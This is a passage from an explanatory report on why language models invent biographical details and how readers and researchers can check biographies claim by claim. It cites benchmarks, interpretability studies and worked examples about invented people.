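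Greater knowledge has not always made models more likely to decline questions they can't answer correctly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, on the older set of questions. Accuracy had risen from 65.4% to 67.2%, but the hallucination rate had also risen, from 63.6% to 72.6%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers rose from about 22.0% to 23.8%. Right and wrong answers had each increased by about 1.8 percentage points, so the net score stayed level. Under a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, both models would have scored below zero, the score for answering nothing, and the newer model would have scored lower. Someone who upgrades to a newer chatbot may therefore get a biography with more true details and more false ones, and find it no easier to tell them apart.

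### From the question to the first word

Some researchers study a model's internal activity to learn why it answers one question and refuses another, which test scores don't show. They look for features, which are patterns of activity that respond to a particular kind of input, and then strengthen or weaken them to see how the output changes.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) and *Do I Know This Entity?* by Ferrando and colleagues both connect refusals to features that respond to familiar names. Roughly, a chat model tends by default to decline when someone asks about a person or thing, but a familiar name activates features that suppress this default, and the model answers.

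The arrangement works as long as the model has stored facts about a familiar name. But a name can turn up often enough to become familiar without the text around it ever giving the fact that the user wants. The default to decline is then off, even though the model has no stored fact to answer with. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, describe such misfires as a source of hallucination. Kalai's birthday may be an example, since his name is on many computer science papers that presumably don't give his date of birth, but nobody has looked inside DeepSeek-V3 to check.

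If so, the risk would be highest for people whose names a model recognizes but about whom it has learned little, such as a local politician, a mid-career academic, a company director with a dozen press mentions, or anyone who shares a name with somebody famous. The risk also largely remains for obscure facts about famous people, because the features respond to the name and not to the fact the user asked for.

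Nguyen and colleagues studied the choice between answering and declining more directly, in ten fairly small models (3 to 14 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers) from five families. Before producing its first token, a model scores every possible token. The researchers separated the tokens that begin an admission of ignorance, such as "Unsure" or "Insufficient evidence", from all the others. The commit-abstain margin is the highest score among the others minus the highest score among the admissions. The model is about to decline if the margin is negative, and to answer otherwise. In one of their examples, a small Qwen model had a margin of +3.25 on a question that nobody can answer. When the model converts its scores into probabilities, that margin makes the best opening for an answer about 26 times as probable as the best opening for an admission.

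The test used 1,000 items from each of three collections: open questions with no definitive answer, reading passages that may not contain the answer, and questions that require several steps, with a needed document removed in the unanswerable cases. The sign of the margin matched what the model went on to write 97.6% of the time, so the first token is a good guide to the whole response.

The margin was lower on average for unanswerable questions and separated them from answerable ones fairly well, so the models did contain a signal that something was missing. The margin's AUROC, the chance that a random answerable question gets a higher margin than a random unanswerable one, averaged 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Yet the margin still favoured an answer on 27% of the unanswerable questions, with a range from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one of Google's Gemma models.

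To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues tracked the margin through the models' layers. A model processes its input in a series of layers, each of which adds to a running total that determines the final scores. A small share of the components, about 5% in the typical model, had most of the influence on the margin. Components that pushed towards an answer tended to be in earlier layers than those that pushed towards declining. Even when a model correctly declined, the running total favoured an answer until about 80% of the way through the layers, then fell steeply. When a model wrongly answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through, then fell too late for the model to decline.

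Switching off the components that favour declining made models answer more, as expected. Switching off the components that favour answering also made them answer more, with 31.7% of responses flipping from declining to answering and 3.4% flipping the other way, so the two sets of components do not simply oppose each other. The components that favour answering come earlier and seem to carry much of the information about whether a question has an answer, so removing them blurred the difference between answerable and unanswerable questions.

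Strengthening the tendency to decline by amplifying the relevant components up to threefold reduced wrongful answers from about 30% of unanswerable questions to 20%, but it also raised wrongful refusals from 32% of answerable questions to nearly 42%. Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small separate program to read the same components and choose whether to answer or decline. It chose correctly 81% of the time, 12 points better than the models' own margin, and cut wrongful refusals to about 13%. This supports their view that these failures come from poor control over information the model has, at least for questions of this kind.

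None of the three collections includes a request for a biography, and the study leaves out wrong answers to questions that do have answers. It also measures only one choice, which the model makes before writing the first word. The first sentence of a profile of Ms Pell is sound because the user supplied the facts for it. The charter comes in the fourth sentence, and much less is known about how a model might stop at that point. The invented part of an account probably comes after a sound beginning, though this is an inference that no one has measured here.

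### What the request takes for granted

A request for a biography presupposes that there are facts to put in it, just as Fisher's question about the day John Major fell in a pond presupposed that he had. Nguyen and colleagues cite large evaluations in which even leading models did not reliably decline to answer questions that rested on a false premise or left out necessary context. Neither larger models nor longer reasoning dependably solved the problem in those evaluations.

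Admitting ignorance is harder in a profile than in answer to a question. "I don't know" is a normal reply to "When was she born?", but a profile has no customary place for it. A careful writer who lacks a fact leaves it out, which makes the text shorter and duller but leaves no other sign. Ms Pell's three facts supported five claims, enough for perhaps two sentences. If the user asks for 500 words, the rest has to come from something other than those facts. Readers can compare an account's length with the amount of evidence behind it in a few seconds, and a large mismatch is a good reason for suspicion.

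Longer accounts are also more likely to contain an error. Kalai and colleagues treat an open-ended response as an error if it contains even one falsehood, though they acknowledge that degrees of error would be more natural for something like a biography. If each atomic claim in a biography independently has a 95% chance of being true, a biography with thirty claims has only about a 21% chance of being free of error. Real claims aren't independent, since a model that confuses two people can get a dozen claims wrong at once, but a long account by a fairly accurate model will still usually contain an error.

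Post-training may add to the pressure. In preference training, people or other models compare responses, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. However, Kalai and colleagues cite work in which training on human and AI feedback reduced hallucinations, including the repetition of conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, which an informed judge can recognise as errors.

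A judge comparing two profiles of Ms Pell can't tell that the charter is invented without the three facts to check it against, and may well prefer the profile that includes it because it reads as if the writer has met her. The WildBench scale would allow the same preference. Kalai and colleagues also report that models acting as judges sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics, where answers are easier to check than details of a stranger's life. None of this measures how preference training affects portraits of private people, but it gives a reason to expect that such training corrects popular myths better than it corrects private details, and to be wary of anecdotes and quoted remarks that make a portrait vivid.

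### Whether invention is inevitable

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, on the grounds that a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Kalai and colleagues list several sources that make this claim, including a 2024 *Scientific American* article titled *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*.

A language model could, in principle, avoid hallucinating altogether. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers only what it can with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". This is consistent with their bound on errors, which applies to calibrated models and implies that an error-free model must be badly calibrated in their sense. Post-training can worsen calibration. OpenAI's published charts for GPT-4 show good calibration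 on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred outputs. The bound therefore doesn't imply that finished chatbots must invent details such as birthdays.

A system limited to a database and a calculator can avoid false statements, but a chatbot has to be useful on topics that nobody listed in advance. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, and by Kalavasis and colleagues, showing that for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data will either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Abstaining avoids invalid statements but leaves out more of the valid ones.

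A model also has to abstain on the right questions. In the SimpleQA experiment, declining whenever two answers disagreed still left 9% to 20% of questions with a wrong answer, because a model can make the same mistake twice. Searching the web helps with published facts, but if nobody has published a person's birthday, the model still has to either guess or say it doesn't know. The 4% hallucination rate of the best Gemini models suggests that developers can reduce invention on factual questions to a very low level if they want to. How many right answers a model must withhold to achieve this depends on how well it can distinguish its good guesses from its bad ones.

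For a private person the trade-off is much gentler than it is for general knowledge. A model that keeps to the three facts about Ms Pell, and to what reasonably follows from them, sacrifices no true answers except lucky ones. It doesn't need to estimate how well it remembers her, because it has nothing to remember. The result would be accurate, if rather short:

> Ms Pell has been the town's archivist since 2009 and knows its records well. She lives close enough to the archive to cycle to work.

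## Checking a biography claim by claim

Three facts were enough to check Ms Pell's profile, but a biography of someone with a public record can make dozens of claims, and the evidence for them is scattered across newspapers, official records and encyclopedias. The usual way to check such a biography is to split it into atomic claims, look for evidence on each and calculate the percentage that have support. That percentage depends a good deal on choices the checker makes.

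### The procedure

Suppose that a chatbot's biography of Oda Brenneck, an invented politician, contains this passage:

> Brenneck entered parliament in 1998 and became transport minister six years later. In that post she pushed through the coastal railway, her finest achievement, before resigning in 2009 to return to engineering.

1. Split the text into atomic claims. The passage has six: the entry into parliament, the ministry, the railway, the railway's rank among her achievements, the resignation, and the reason for it. The reason needs a line of its own because records may confirm that she resigned in 2009 without mentioning why.
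2. Make each claim understandable by itself. "Six years later" becomes "in 2004", and "there" becomes "as transport minister". The instructions for this step in *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment* (2026) are to use full names where the text supplies them, to add no outside knowledge, and to leave an expression unchanged if the context doesn't settle what it refers to. Claimify, the tool that *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) introduces, identifies sentences whose meaning stays ambiguous even in context. Guessing at those would mean checking a claim that the biography may not have made.
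3. Set aside what no source could settle. "Her finest achievement" is an opinion. *DecMetrics* (2025) also mentions examples and hypotheticals, which could otherwise count unfairly against a text. A claim that Brenneck plays the cello stays in, even if nobody can find evidence for it, because a source could in principle settle it.
4. Find evidence, after making sure whom the name refers to. *mimeo* (2026), a program that gathers material on experts, begins with a web search to see whether several notable people share the name, and asks the user to choose if they do. It is also safer to search for the person than for the claim, since a search for the claim may turn up pages that repeat it.
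5. Give each claim a verdict. The evidence supports it, contradicts it, or doesn't settle it.
6. Add up. Factual precision is the number of supported claims divided by the number of checkable claims.

Splitting a claim can distort it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covers that guarantees that splitting a claim preserves its truth. After checking the pieces, a reader should therefore reread the original passage and check whether it implies anything that the pieces don't.

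### Thirty claims, several scores

Suppose the full biography contains 33 claims, 3 of which are opinions. Of the other 30, sources support 21, contradict 3 and neither confirm nor contradict 6. The table compares the full biography with a version that stops after the first 10 claims, which cover basics such as her nationality and her offices.

| | Full biography | First ten claims only |
|---|---|---|
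| Supported | 21 | 10 |
| Contradicted | 3 | 0 |
| Unsettled | 6 | 0 |
| Precision, unsettled claims count as errors | 21/30 = 70% | 100% |
| Precision, unsettled claims left out | 21/24 = 87.5% | 100% |

If the sources are right, between 70% and 90% of the claims in the full biography are correct, depending on how many of the six unsettled claims are true. The 87.5% figure applies to the full biography only if the unsettled claims are as reliable as the others. That is doubtful, since a model is most likely to have invented the details that no source mentions.

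The gap between the two scores can be much wider in practice. In *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles from memory and checked a sample of the claims. In a random sample of GPT-5-mini's articles on all kinds of subjects, the evidence supported 68.4% of claims, contradicted 1.2% and left 30.5% unsettled. Precision was 97.1% with the unsettled claims excluded and 68.4% with them counted as errors. As the articles moved further from the starting topic, the unsettled share rose from 4% to 43%, while the contradicted share stayed at 2% or less.

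Saeed and Razniewski interpret this mainly as a sign that models know obscure things that the sources don't cover. But a model that invented obscure details would produce much the same figures, because sources rarely deny events that never happened. They acknowledge that they can't tell from the evidence which explanation is right. A score is easier to interpret when it is reported with all three counts.

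The shortened biography has a perfect score because it leaves out all the risky claims. Min and colleagues found that precision falls towards the end of a biography, so cutting the end tends to raise the score. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) compared a small Llama model with five retrained versions of it. The version with the highest precision on biographies made an average of only 0.6 claims per biography.

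### What the account leaves out

To penalise omissions, a score needs recall, the share of the facts an account should contain that it does contain. This requires a view of what it should contain. A common shortcut sets a target number of supported claims, K, and calculates

> recall = supported claims / K, up to a maximum of 1
>
> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With K at 20, the full biography has a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.82, while the short one has a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. With K at 10, the short one has an F1 of 1, which is higher than the full one's. Researchers often set K to the median number of claims that a group of models makes. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the group could move F1 by more than 0.1 for the same texts.

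A target number also treats a conviction and a hobby as equal. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, instead extract a list of facts from the sources and have a model rate each from 1 to 5 for relevance to the request and for salience, meaning how central the fact is to the topic. Each rating is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and their weighted sum is the fact's importance. With equal weights, five facts about Brenneck might look like this:

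| Fact in the sources | Relevance | Salience | Importance | In the biography? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport minister, 2004–2009 | 5 | 5 | 2.00 | Yes |
| Convicted of taking a bribe in 2011 | 5 | 5 | 2.00 | No |
| Studied civil engineering | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Grew up in a port town | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Sings in a choir | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | Yes |

Plain recall is 4 out of 5, or 80%. Weighted recall is 4.00 out of 6.00, or 67%. Even 67% seems high for a biography that omits the conviction, so a reader should look at the most important missing facts as well as the score.

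Jafari and colleagues tested six small or older models on the 183 people from the 2023 study by Min and colleagues. Precision was between 6% and 14%, and unweighted recall was between 3% and 11%. These figures are suspiciously low, since human checkers in 2023 found a precision of 58% for ChatGPT's biographies of the same people, while GPT-4o-mini, a later model, scored 13% here. The difference is probably due more to the automated search for evidence, which found only about 11 facts per person, than to the models. The finding that models cover the few most important facts better than the full list depends less on whether the absolute scores are accurate.

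Searching the web helps precision more than recall. *PolitNuggets* (Zhu, 2026) tested search agents, models that run their own web searches, on compiling the careers of 400 politicians. Starting from Wikipedia's article, the system built on Grok 4 Fast reached 89% precision and 70% recall for American politicians, and 87% and 62% for others. When a match also required the exact title and the starting and ending months, its F1 for Americans fell from 0.77 to 0.50. The recall figures may be too high, since the list of facts to find came from what such systems had found. A judge model also checked new claims against passages that the system itself had saved, so it wouldn't reliably catch a passage about the wrong person.

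### Choosing the evidence and the judge

The method became popular through FActScore in 2023. Min and colleagues sampled people who had Wikipedia pages, asked three commercial systems for biographies, and paid freelancers about $4 per biography to check every claim against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the claims from InstructGPT, 58.3% from ChatGPT and 71.5% from Perplexity, which could search the web. For ChatGPT, the share fell from 80% for the people most common in training text to 16% for the rarest. These systems are long out of date, but the pattern fits the statistical argument about rare facts.

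Because of that price, most later work has used models as judges, and these models need a source to check claims against. When Min and colleagues had ChatGPT judge InstructGPT's biographies without a source, it estimated their precision at 82%, almost twice what people had found. With passages from Wikipedia in the prompt, its estimate was 48%. Some newer methods use a model's internal signals instead of a source, as in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026). These methods are mainly of interest when no source is available.

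VeriScore, a successor from 2024, extracts only checkable claims and compares each with ten web search results. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked biography claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead, precision fell by about twenty points, and the article supported only two fifths of the claims that web results had supported. Many of the remaining claims may well be true, since the web covers more than Wikipedia, but the web also includes more people who share the subject's name and more copies of false stories.

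Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. VeriScore matched their consensus on 84% of them, while the two agreed with each other on only 78%. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. So a rejection by this kind of checker is a reason to recheck the claim, not to delete it automatically.

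Someone assessing thousands of biographies can combine a few careful human labels with many from a judge model. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of 10,000 claims. People then check 250 of those claims and accept 72%, while the judge accepted 81% of the same 250. The judge's acceptance rate was 9 points too high on that sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 claims is 80 − 9, or 71%.

In *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) extend this to several judges with different prices and calculate how many labels to buy from each. They tested the method on biographies that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote of 524 computer scientists, comparing each biography with known facts about the person. The cheap judges were one to three copies of a smaller Gemini model, which could debate their verdicts. With 250 careful labels, the method had a lower error than the simpler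 alternatives at every budget.

The careful labels in that experiment came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that had written the biographies, rather than from people. Each label was the majority vote of five verdicts, though Cowen-Breen and colleagues cite earlier work in which such votes agreed with people more than 95% of the time. The method also corrects only an average, so it can't identify which claims in a particular biography are wrong.

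### A researcher checks his own biography

Martin Monperrus, a software engineering researcher at KTH in Stockholm, could check the models' claims without searching for sources because the claims were about him. In *MonperrusBench* (2026), he gave each model the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" and counted the false statements in the response. He ran the queries between April 2025 and February 2026 through the companies' programming interfaces, not their chat websites. His results table lists 33 models, although the abstract mentions 29.

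| False statements | Number of models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| 1–2 | 6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1, GPT-4o |
| 4–5 | 7 | Gemini 3 Pro preview, Grok 3, GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| 7–9 | 6 | GPT-4, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2, Grok 4 |
| 10 or more | 1 | gpt-oss-20b |

Newer models sometimes made more errors than older ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash made no errors, while Gemini 3 Pro preview made four. GPT-5.1 made two, though the GPT-5 versions immediately before and after it made none.

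The models' false details about Monperrus's doctorate varied the most. He received it in 2008 from the University of Rennes 1 for work on model-driven software engineering. Models changed the year to 2007 or 2009, the place to Lille or Bordeaux, and the topic to subjects such as genetic algorithms and debugging. They placed his postdoctoral work at McGill or Gothenburg instead of Darmstadt, and made up research groups with convincing abbreviations, such as SWIT for "Software Improvement Technology". Grok 4 described him as an ACM Distinguished Scientist, listed best-paper awards he never won, and added an interest in photography.

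These are mostly details that a researcher in his field might have. Some were close to the truth, such as the claim that he wrote a tool called RepairThemAll, which his former students had built without him. Different models also made the same mistakes. Three wrongly listed a grant from the European Research Council, and three wrongly dated his doctorate to 2007, so someone comparing their answers could have taken the agreement for confirmation.

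The thirteen models' zero-error scores need some caution because Monperrus counted errors but not claims. Precision can't be calculated from his results, and a model that said almost nothing could score zero. GPT-5 nano gave the shortest response and made no errors, while gpt-oss-20b gave the longest, at eight times that length, and made the most errors. He lists six of the thirteen among the models that wrote in the first person, with phrases like "I don't have", which suggests that some of them partly declined. Another model, a large Qwen, replied that there was no widely recognised person of that name. Monperrus accepts this as correct but points out that it is no use as a biography.

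The study also covers only one man and one prompt. Monperrus has no known namesakes, which rules out one of the most common sources of error, and he has a longer trail of publications than most private people. The counts are more useful for showing what kinds of error to expect than for ranking the models. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) applied a similar method to a model-written autobiography, comparing its daily entries with independent records of the life it described. Specific details such as dates and named events failed the check on most days.

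Monperrus then tested whether models could do the checking. He gave five judge models each biography and a list of all the false statements he had found across the biographies, and asked which of those statements the biography contained. In this test, precision is the share of a judge's flags that were right, and recall is the share of the errors that the judge found.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
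|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro preview | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

The best judge had made four errors in its own biography of him. Recognising an error from a list is much easier than avoiding it or finding one that nobody has listed, which is what a reader usually needs to do. A score of 0.93 on this task therefore doesn't mean that Gemini would catch 93% of the errors in a new biography.

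### Padding with safe claims

Adding claims that are nearly impossible to get wrong raises a biography's precision. If Brenneck's biography had ten more such claims, such as that she was a politician and that she held public office, its precision would rise from 70% to 77.5% (31 of 40) with every error still in place. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, showed that models can easily get above 80% by repeating obvious claims. In one of their examples, a model writes that the footballer Adil Rami is a professional player, belongs to a squad and plays in a league.

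When one claim implies another, their remedy counts only one of them. It then gives each remaining claim a weight of −log P, where P is the probability of the claim given only things that are true of practically anyone in a biography, such as that the person exists and is famous. With natural logarithms, a claim with a 99% chance of being true on that basis weighs 0.01, and one with a 1% chance weighs 4.6. A reader without software can get most of the benefit by crossing out repetitions and anything that would fit nearly every politician before counting.

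The problem also occurs when nobody is trying to cheat. In the 2026 comparison by Amatya and colleagues, 36% to 46% of the biographies written by each model that answered at length contained supported claims irrelevant to the request. Filtering these claims out lowered precision by 4 to 7 points. The real effect is probably smaller, because the human checkers agreed with only 55% of the filter's removals.

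Weighting claims by importance also makes serious errors count for more. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) tested such a measure on answers with deliberate errors in their key information. For questions with a single answer, weighted precision fell from 73% to 49%, while the standard measure changed less. When the key information was missing instead of wrong, weighted precision hardly changed, and the omission showed up only in recall.

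### True claims about two people

*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) reports that a Llama model merged two men named Dick Hanley into one. The biography gave him the birth year of a swimmer (1936) and the death year of an American football coach (1970). Its FActScore was 100% because each claim had support on one of the two men's Wikipedia pages. A checker that counted any page about anyone of the same name as evidence could also pass a false claim of a criminal conviction, as in the merger of Ashley MacIsaac with another man.

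The fix is to decide which claims a reader would take to be about the same person, find the one real person who fits them best, and check them all against sources on that person alone. Chiang and Lee tried this on biographies for names that several people on Wikipedia share. Under human checking, ChatGPT's precision fell from 98% to 92%, and the Llama model's fell from 95% to 78%. Another model, Tulu, scored below Llama on the ordinary measure but above it on the stricter one. Tulu was better at distinguishing people with the same name, though Llama copied its sources more faithfully.

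Searching for a person's name can bring up sources about someone else with the same name. *Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction* (2026) describes a search for Christos P. Panagopoulos, a Greek ambassador without a Wikipedia page, whose name brings up a physicist. The system used his middle initial, birthplace, legal training, career dates and diplomatic title to sort 245 search results, and kept 25, none of them about the physicist. This is one success that the developers chose to present, but a reader can use the same method. Two or three matching details besides the name are usually enough to rule out a namesake, provided they come from the source and not from the biography being checked.

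### True claims in a misleading order

Suppose Brenneck resigned in 2009 and auditors criticised the railway's costs in 2010. A biography that mentions the criticism first and then continues "she resigned and went back to engineering" contains only true claims, but most readers will conclude that she resigned because of the criticism.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test from 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books. A model rewrote each summary as if the same events had happened in a different order. FActScore's AUROC for telling the accurate summaries from the rearranged ones was 0.50, no better than guessing. The best result, 0.64, came from using GPT-4o-mini to evaluate each text as a whole. Current models would probably do better at that, but a stronger model wouldn't fix the problem with FActScore, because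 the method checks each claim separately and ignores the order of events.

Zheng and colleagues propose checking the order of events as well as each claim, which improved on earlier claim-by-claim methods by more than 8%. With a biography, a reader can put the dated claims on a timeline and compare it with the order of the text. It also helps to list the links made by words such as "after", "despite" and "because" as separate claims. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence saying that Tokyo has 14 million people *because* Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are right, so a checker will find the error only by listing the "because".

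### Citations

A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist or because it doesn't support the sentence. Invented sources are still common when models cite from memory. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) classified 24,518 responses to requests for references and found no publication with the given title in 55% of cases, or 35% for the five models released in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10%, but it declined half of the requests, and 21% of the references it gave were fabricated. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), the rates across ten models ranged from 11% for GPT-5-mini to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

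These studies test only whether a source exists, not whether it supports the sentence. Min and colleagues found that Perplexity's 2023 biographies had citations on 36.0% of the supported sentences and 37.6% of the unsupported ones, so having a citation did not make a sentence more likely to be right. That was one early system, and newer ones may cite more carefully, but the Munich court found the same fault in Google's summaries in 2026.

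The only reliable check is to open the page and find the passage that states the claim, about the right person and with the same date and wording where these matter. If the passage isn't there, the claim is unsettled again until other evidence turns up. For a serious accusation, it is worth also checking the source that the page relies on. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia article stating that Sajid Nadiadwala had won various debut awards for directing the film *Kick*. A table in Wikipedia listed one award, and the news article cited for the others didn't support the claim.

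## Judging an account when no source is at hand

Many accounts have no citations and describe people about whom a search finds little or nothing. The reader can still test the model that wrote the account. Such tests can show that a detail probably has no basis, but they are much worse at showing that a detail is true, because they measure the model and not the person. They also assume that the model wrote from memory, so they work best with a chatbot's web search switched off.

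### Whether the model recognises the person

The easiest test is a single question in a new conversation. It gives the person's name and just enough context to identify them, asks for information about them, and allows "unknown" as an answer. One fact in the reply is enough to show recognition if it is specific, true only of this person, absent from the question and hard to guess. The title of a pamphlet Ms Pell really wrote would count, but a statement that she has preserved many historical documents would not, because that is true of any archivist.

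In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) asked 36 models this question about 4,685 people and artifacts, such as software tools and research methods. The question gave a person's role and field but no achievements. A judge model compared each response with a reference text and gave credit only for a fact that met the conditions above. The NameRank of a person or artifact is the share of the 36 models that earned credit.

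| Group | Average NameRank |
|---|---|
| Nobel laureates in physics, 2000–2023 | 0.98 |
| Winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics | 0.96 |
| Computer science faculty | 0.55 |
| Working researchers | 0.40 |
| Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 0.12 |
| People credited in the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's report on that model | 0.09 |
| Invented people | 0.02 or less |

A score of 0.12 means that only about four of the 36 models recognised the average gold medallist. Li and Shi attribute the pattern to how many documents repeat a name. A medal produces few of them, while a widely used tool or method produces many. Even then, the tool usually scores higher than its maker. The programming library Tianshou scored 0.78 and its creator, Jiayi Weng, 0.22. An impressive career is therefore a poor reason to assume that a model has information about someone, and most people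 have left fewer traces online than an olympiad winner.

A model may also answer without recognizing the person. About a third of the responses that weren't refusals (43,831 of 128,349) contained no creditable fact. Some models never replied "unknown" and produced a confident biography for every name. These biographies were often on topic, since a model that reads "professor of computer science" in the question can write plausibly about computer science. On a common automatic measure of similarity to the reference text, responses without a creditable fact averaged 0.80 and the others averaged 0.88, but the scores overlapped too much for any cutoff to separate the two groups.

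A reader who puts too much detail into the question can be misled in the same way. In a side experiment with 11 pairs of creators and creations, Li and Shi added the creation's name to the question about its creator. Recognition didn't improve (the average change was −0.01). An earlier scoring rule had shown an improvement, but only because the models repeated the name in the question.

If a model fails the test, any detail in its account that goes beyond the prompt is a guess. A pass shows only that the model has some material about the person, and the rest of the account may still contain inventions or facts about a namesake. Testing the same model that wrote the account also helps, because models disagreed most about little-known people.

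### Invented names as a control

A reader who can't verify even one fact can still run a control by sending the same request about somebody who doesn't exist. For example, the reader could ask for a profile of an invented Mr Tarn, who has been the archivist of another town since 2011 and walks to work. If the model says he rescued a medieval map from a flooded cellar, then the vividness of its story about Ms Pell's lost charter is no evidence that she found one.

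Li and Shi used invented names to check their scoring. Invented people scored close to zero. Invented papers scored 0.06 because a descriptive title allows some lucky guesses about the contents. These low scores show that the judge model rarely gave credit for fabrication, but the models being tested may still have fabricated.

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) measured how often models refrain from inventing an account. They recombined parts of real names and terms into 62,411 new ones, such as "Delta Air train crash" and "Octave of Florian", and kept only those with no exact match in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A model that described one of these things, instead of declining or doubting that it existed, was almost certainly making the description up. When asked where the Delta Air train crash happened, Google's Gemma 3 12B placed it in North Tarrytown, New York.

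The models' answers depended heavily on whether a question asked if an invented event, work or place existed, or assumed it did by asking what it was, when it began or where it took place. For some of the 23 models tested, the table gives the share of these questions that each answered as if the thing were real.

| Model | "Does it exist?" | "What is it?" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 86% |
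| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning effort | 5% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9% | 31% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8% | 24% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 4% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% |

A request for a profile resembles the second kind of question. The two Qwen models in the table also show that a larger model isn't always safer. A low rate doesn't always indicate good judgment either, because the models that declined most often on invented things also tended to decline more often on real ones.

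Jung and Gonen compared these results with results for real things, both rare and common. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and subject matter, the rate at which models declined to answer about invented things correlated at 0.78 with the rate for rare things, but at only 0.31 with the rate for common ones. (A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no linear relation.) An invented name is therefore a reasonable stand-in for an obscure real one. But the benchmark covers technical terms, events, works and places, not people, so applying this to biographies is an extrapolation.

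A response that declines to answer can also contain false claims. Jung and Gonen read 64 such responses and found false claims about related matters in 11. One response from a Qwen model correctly cast doubt on the train crash, but then described a 2017 derailment near Atlanta's airport that had supposedly grounded a Delta plane.

### Asking the model what it knows

It would be simpler to ask a model how much it knows about a person and trust the answer. Li and Shi tried this with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They showed each model thousands of pairs of names, drawn from 400 real and 30 invented ones, and asked which of the two it knew more about. The model could also answer that it knew both equally well or recognised neither. They then used these answers to rank the names for each model.

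The models' rankings of how much they knew about each person mostly followed general prominence. The three companies' models produced rankings that correlated at about 0.90 with one another, although the models differ in what they can state. Among names that a model recognised, its ranking had almost no correlation with its own record of answers (between −0.09 and 0.04). So a model's statement that it knows a lot about someone is mainly evidence that the person is well known.

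The near-zero figure probably overstates the problem. The record consisted of one response per name, scored by how much of the reference text it covered, and Li and Shi concede that this is a poor scale for comparing depth of knowledge between people. A model may be able to give several accurate facts about someone that the reference text omits.

Models' denials that they knew a person were more useful than their claims of knowledge. In 684 pairs that set an invented name against one the model recognised, the models chose the invented name only once. When both names were real but the model's record showed knowledge of just one, it picked the right one 63% to 74% of the time and the wrong one 9% to 14% of the time, and otherwise mostly declined to choose. It therefore helps to ask whether the model recognises a person before requesting an account, with "no" as an explicit option. A "no" is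 a good reason to distrust any biography the model then writes, though a "yes" is no evidence that any particular sentence in it is correct.

### Asking again

To test a particular sentence, a reader can ask the model for the same fact several times, starting a new conversation each time because a model tends to repeat an answer it has already given in the same conversation. The answers should mostly agree if the model has stored the fact, but may well differ if it is picking among plausible continuations. The question shouldn't contain the detail being tested. For the invented politician in the previous section, a reader could ask "Where was Oda Brenneck born?" rather than "Was she born in Hamburg?"

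Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, made this into a statistical test. It targets arbitrary wrong answers, which they call confabulations, though other researchers use that word for errors that persist. Because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Hamburg" and "She was born in Hamburg", the test uses semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings.

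The calculation starts by sorting the answers into groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. "Northern Germany" gets a group of its own, because it doesn't imply Hamburg, even though the two are compatible. *HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of detection methods, gives the formula in its simplest form, where p is the share of answers in a group and the sum runs over all groups:

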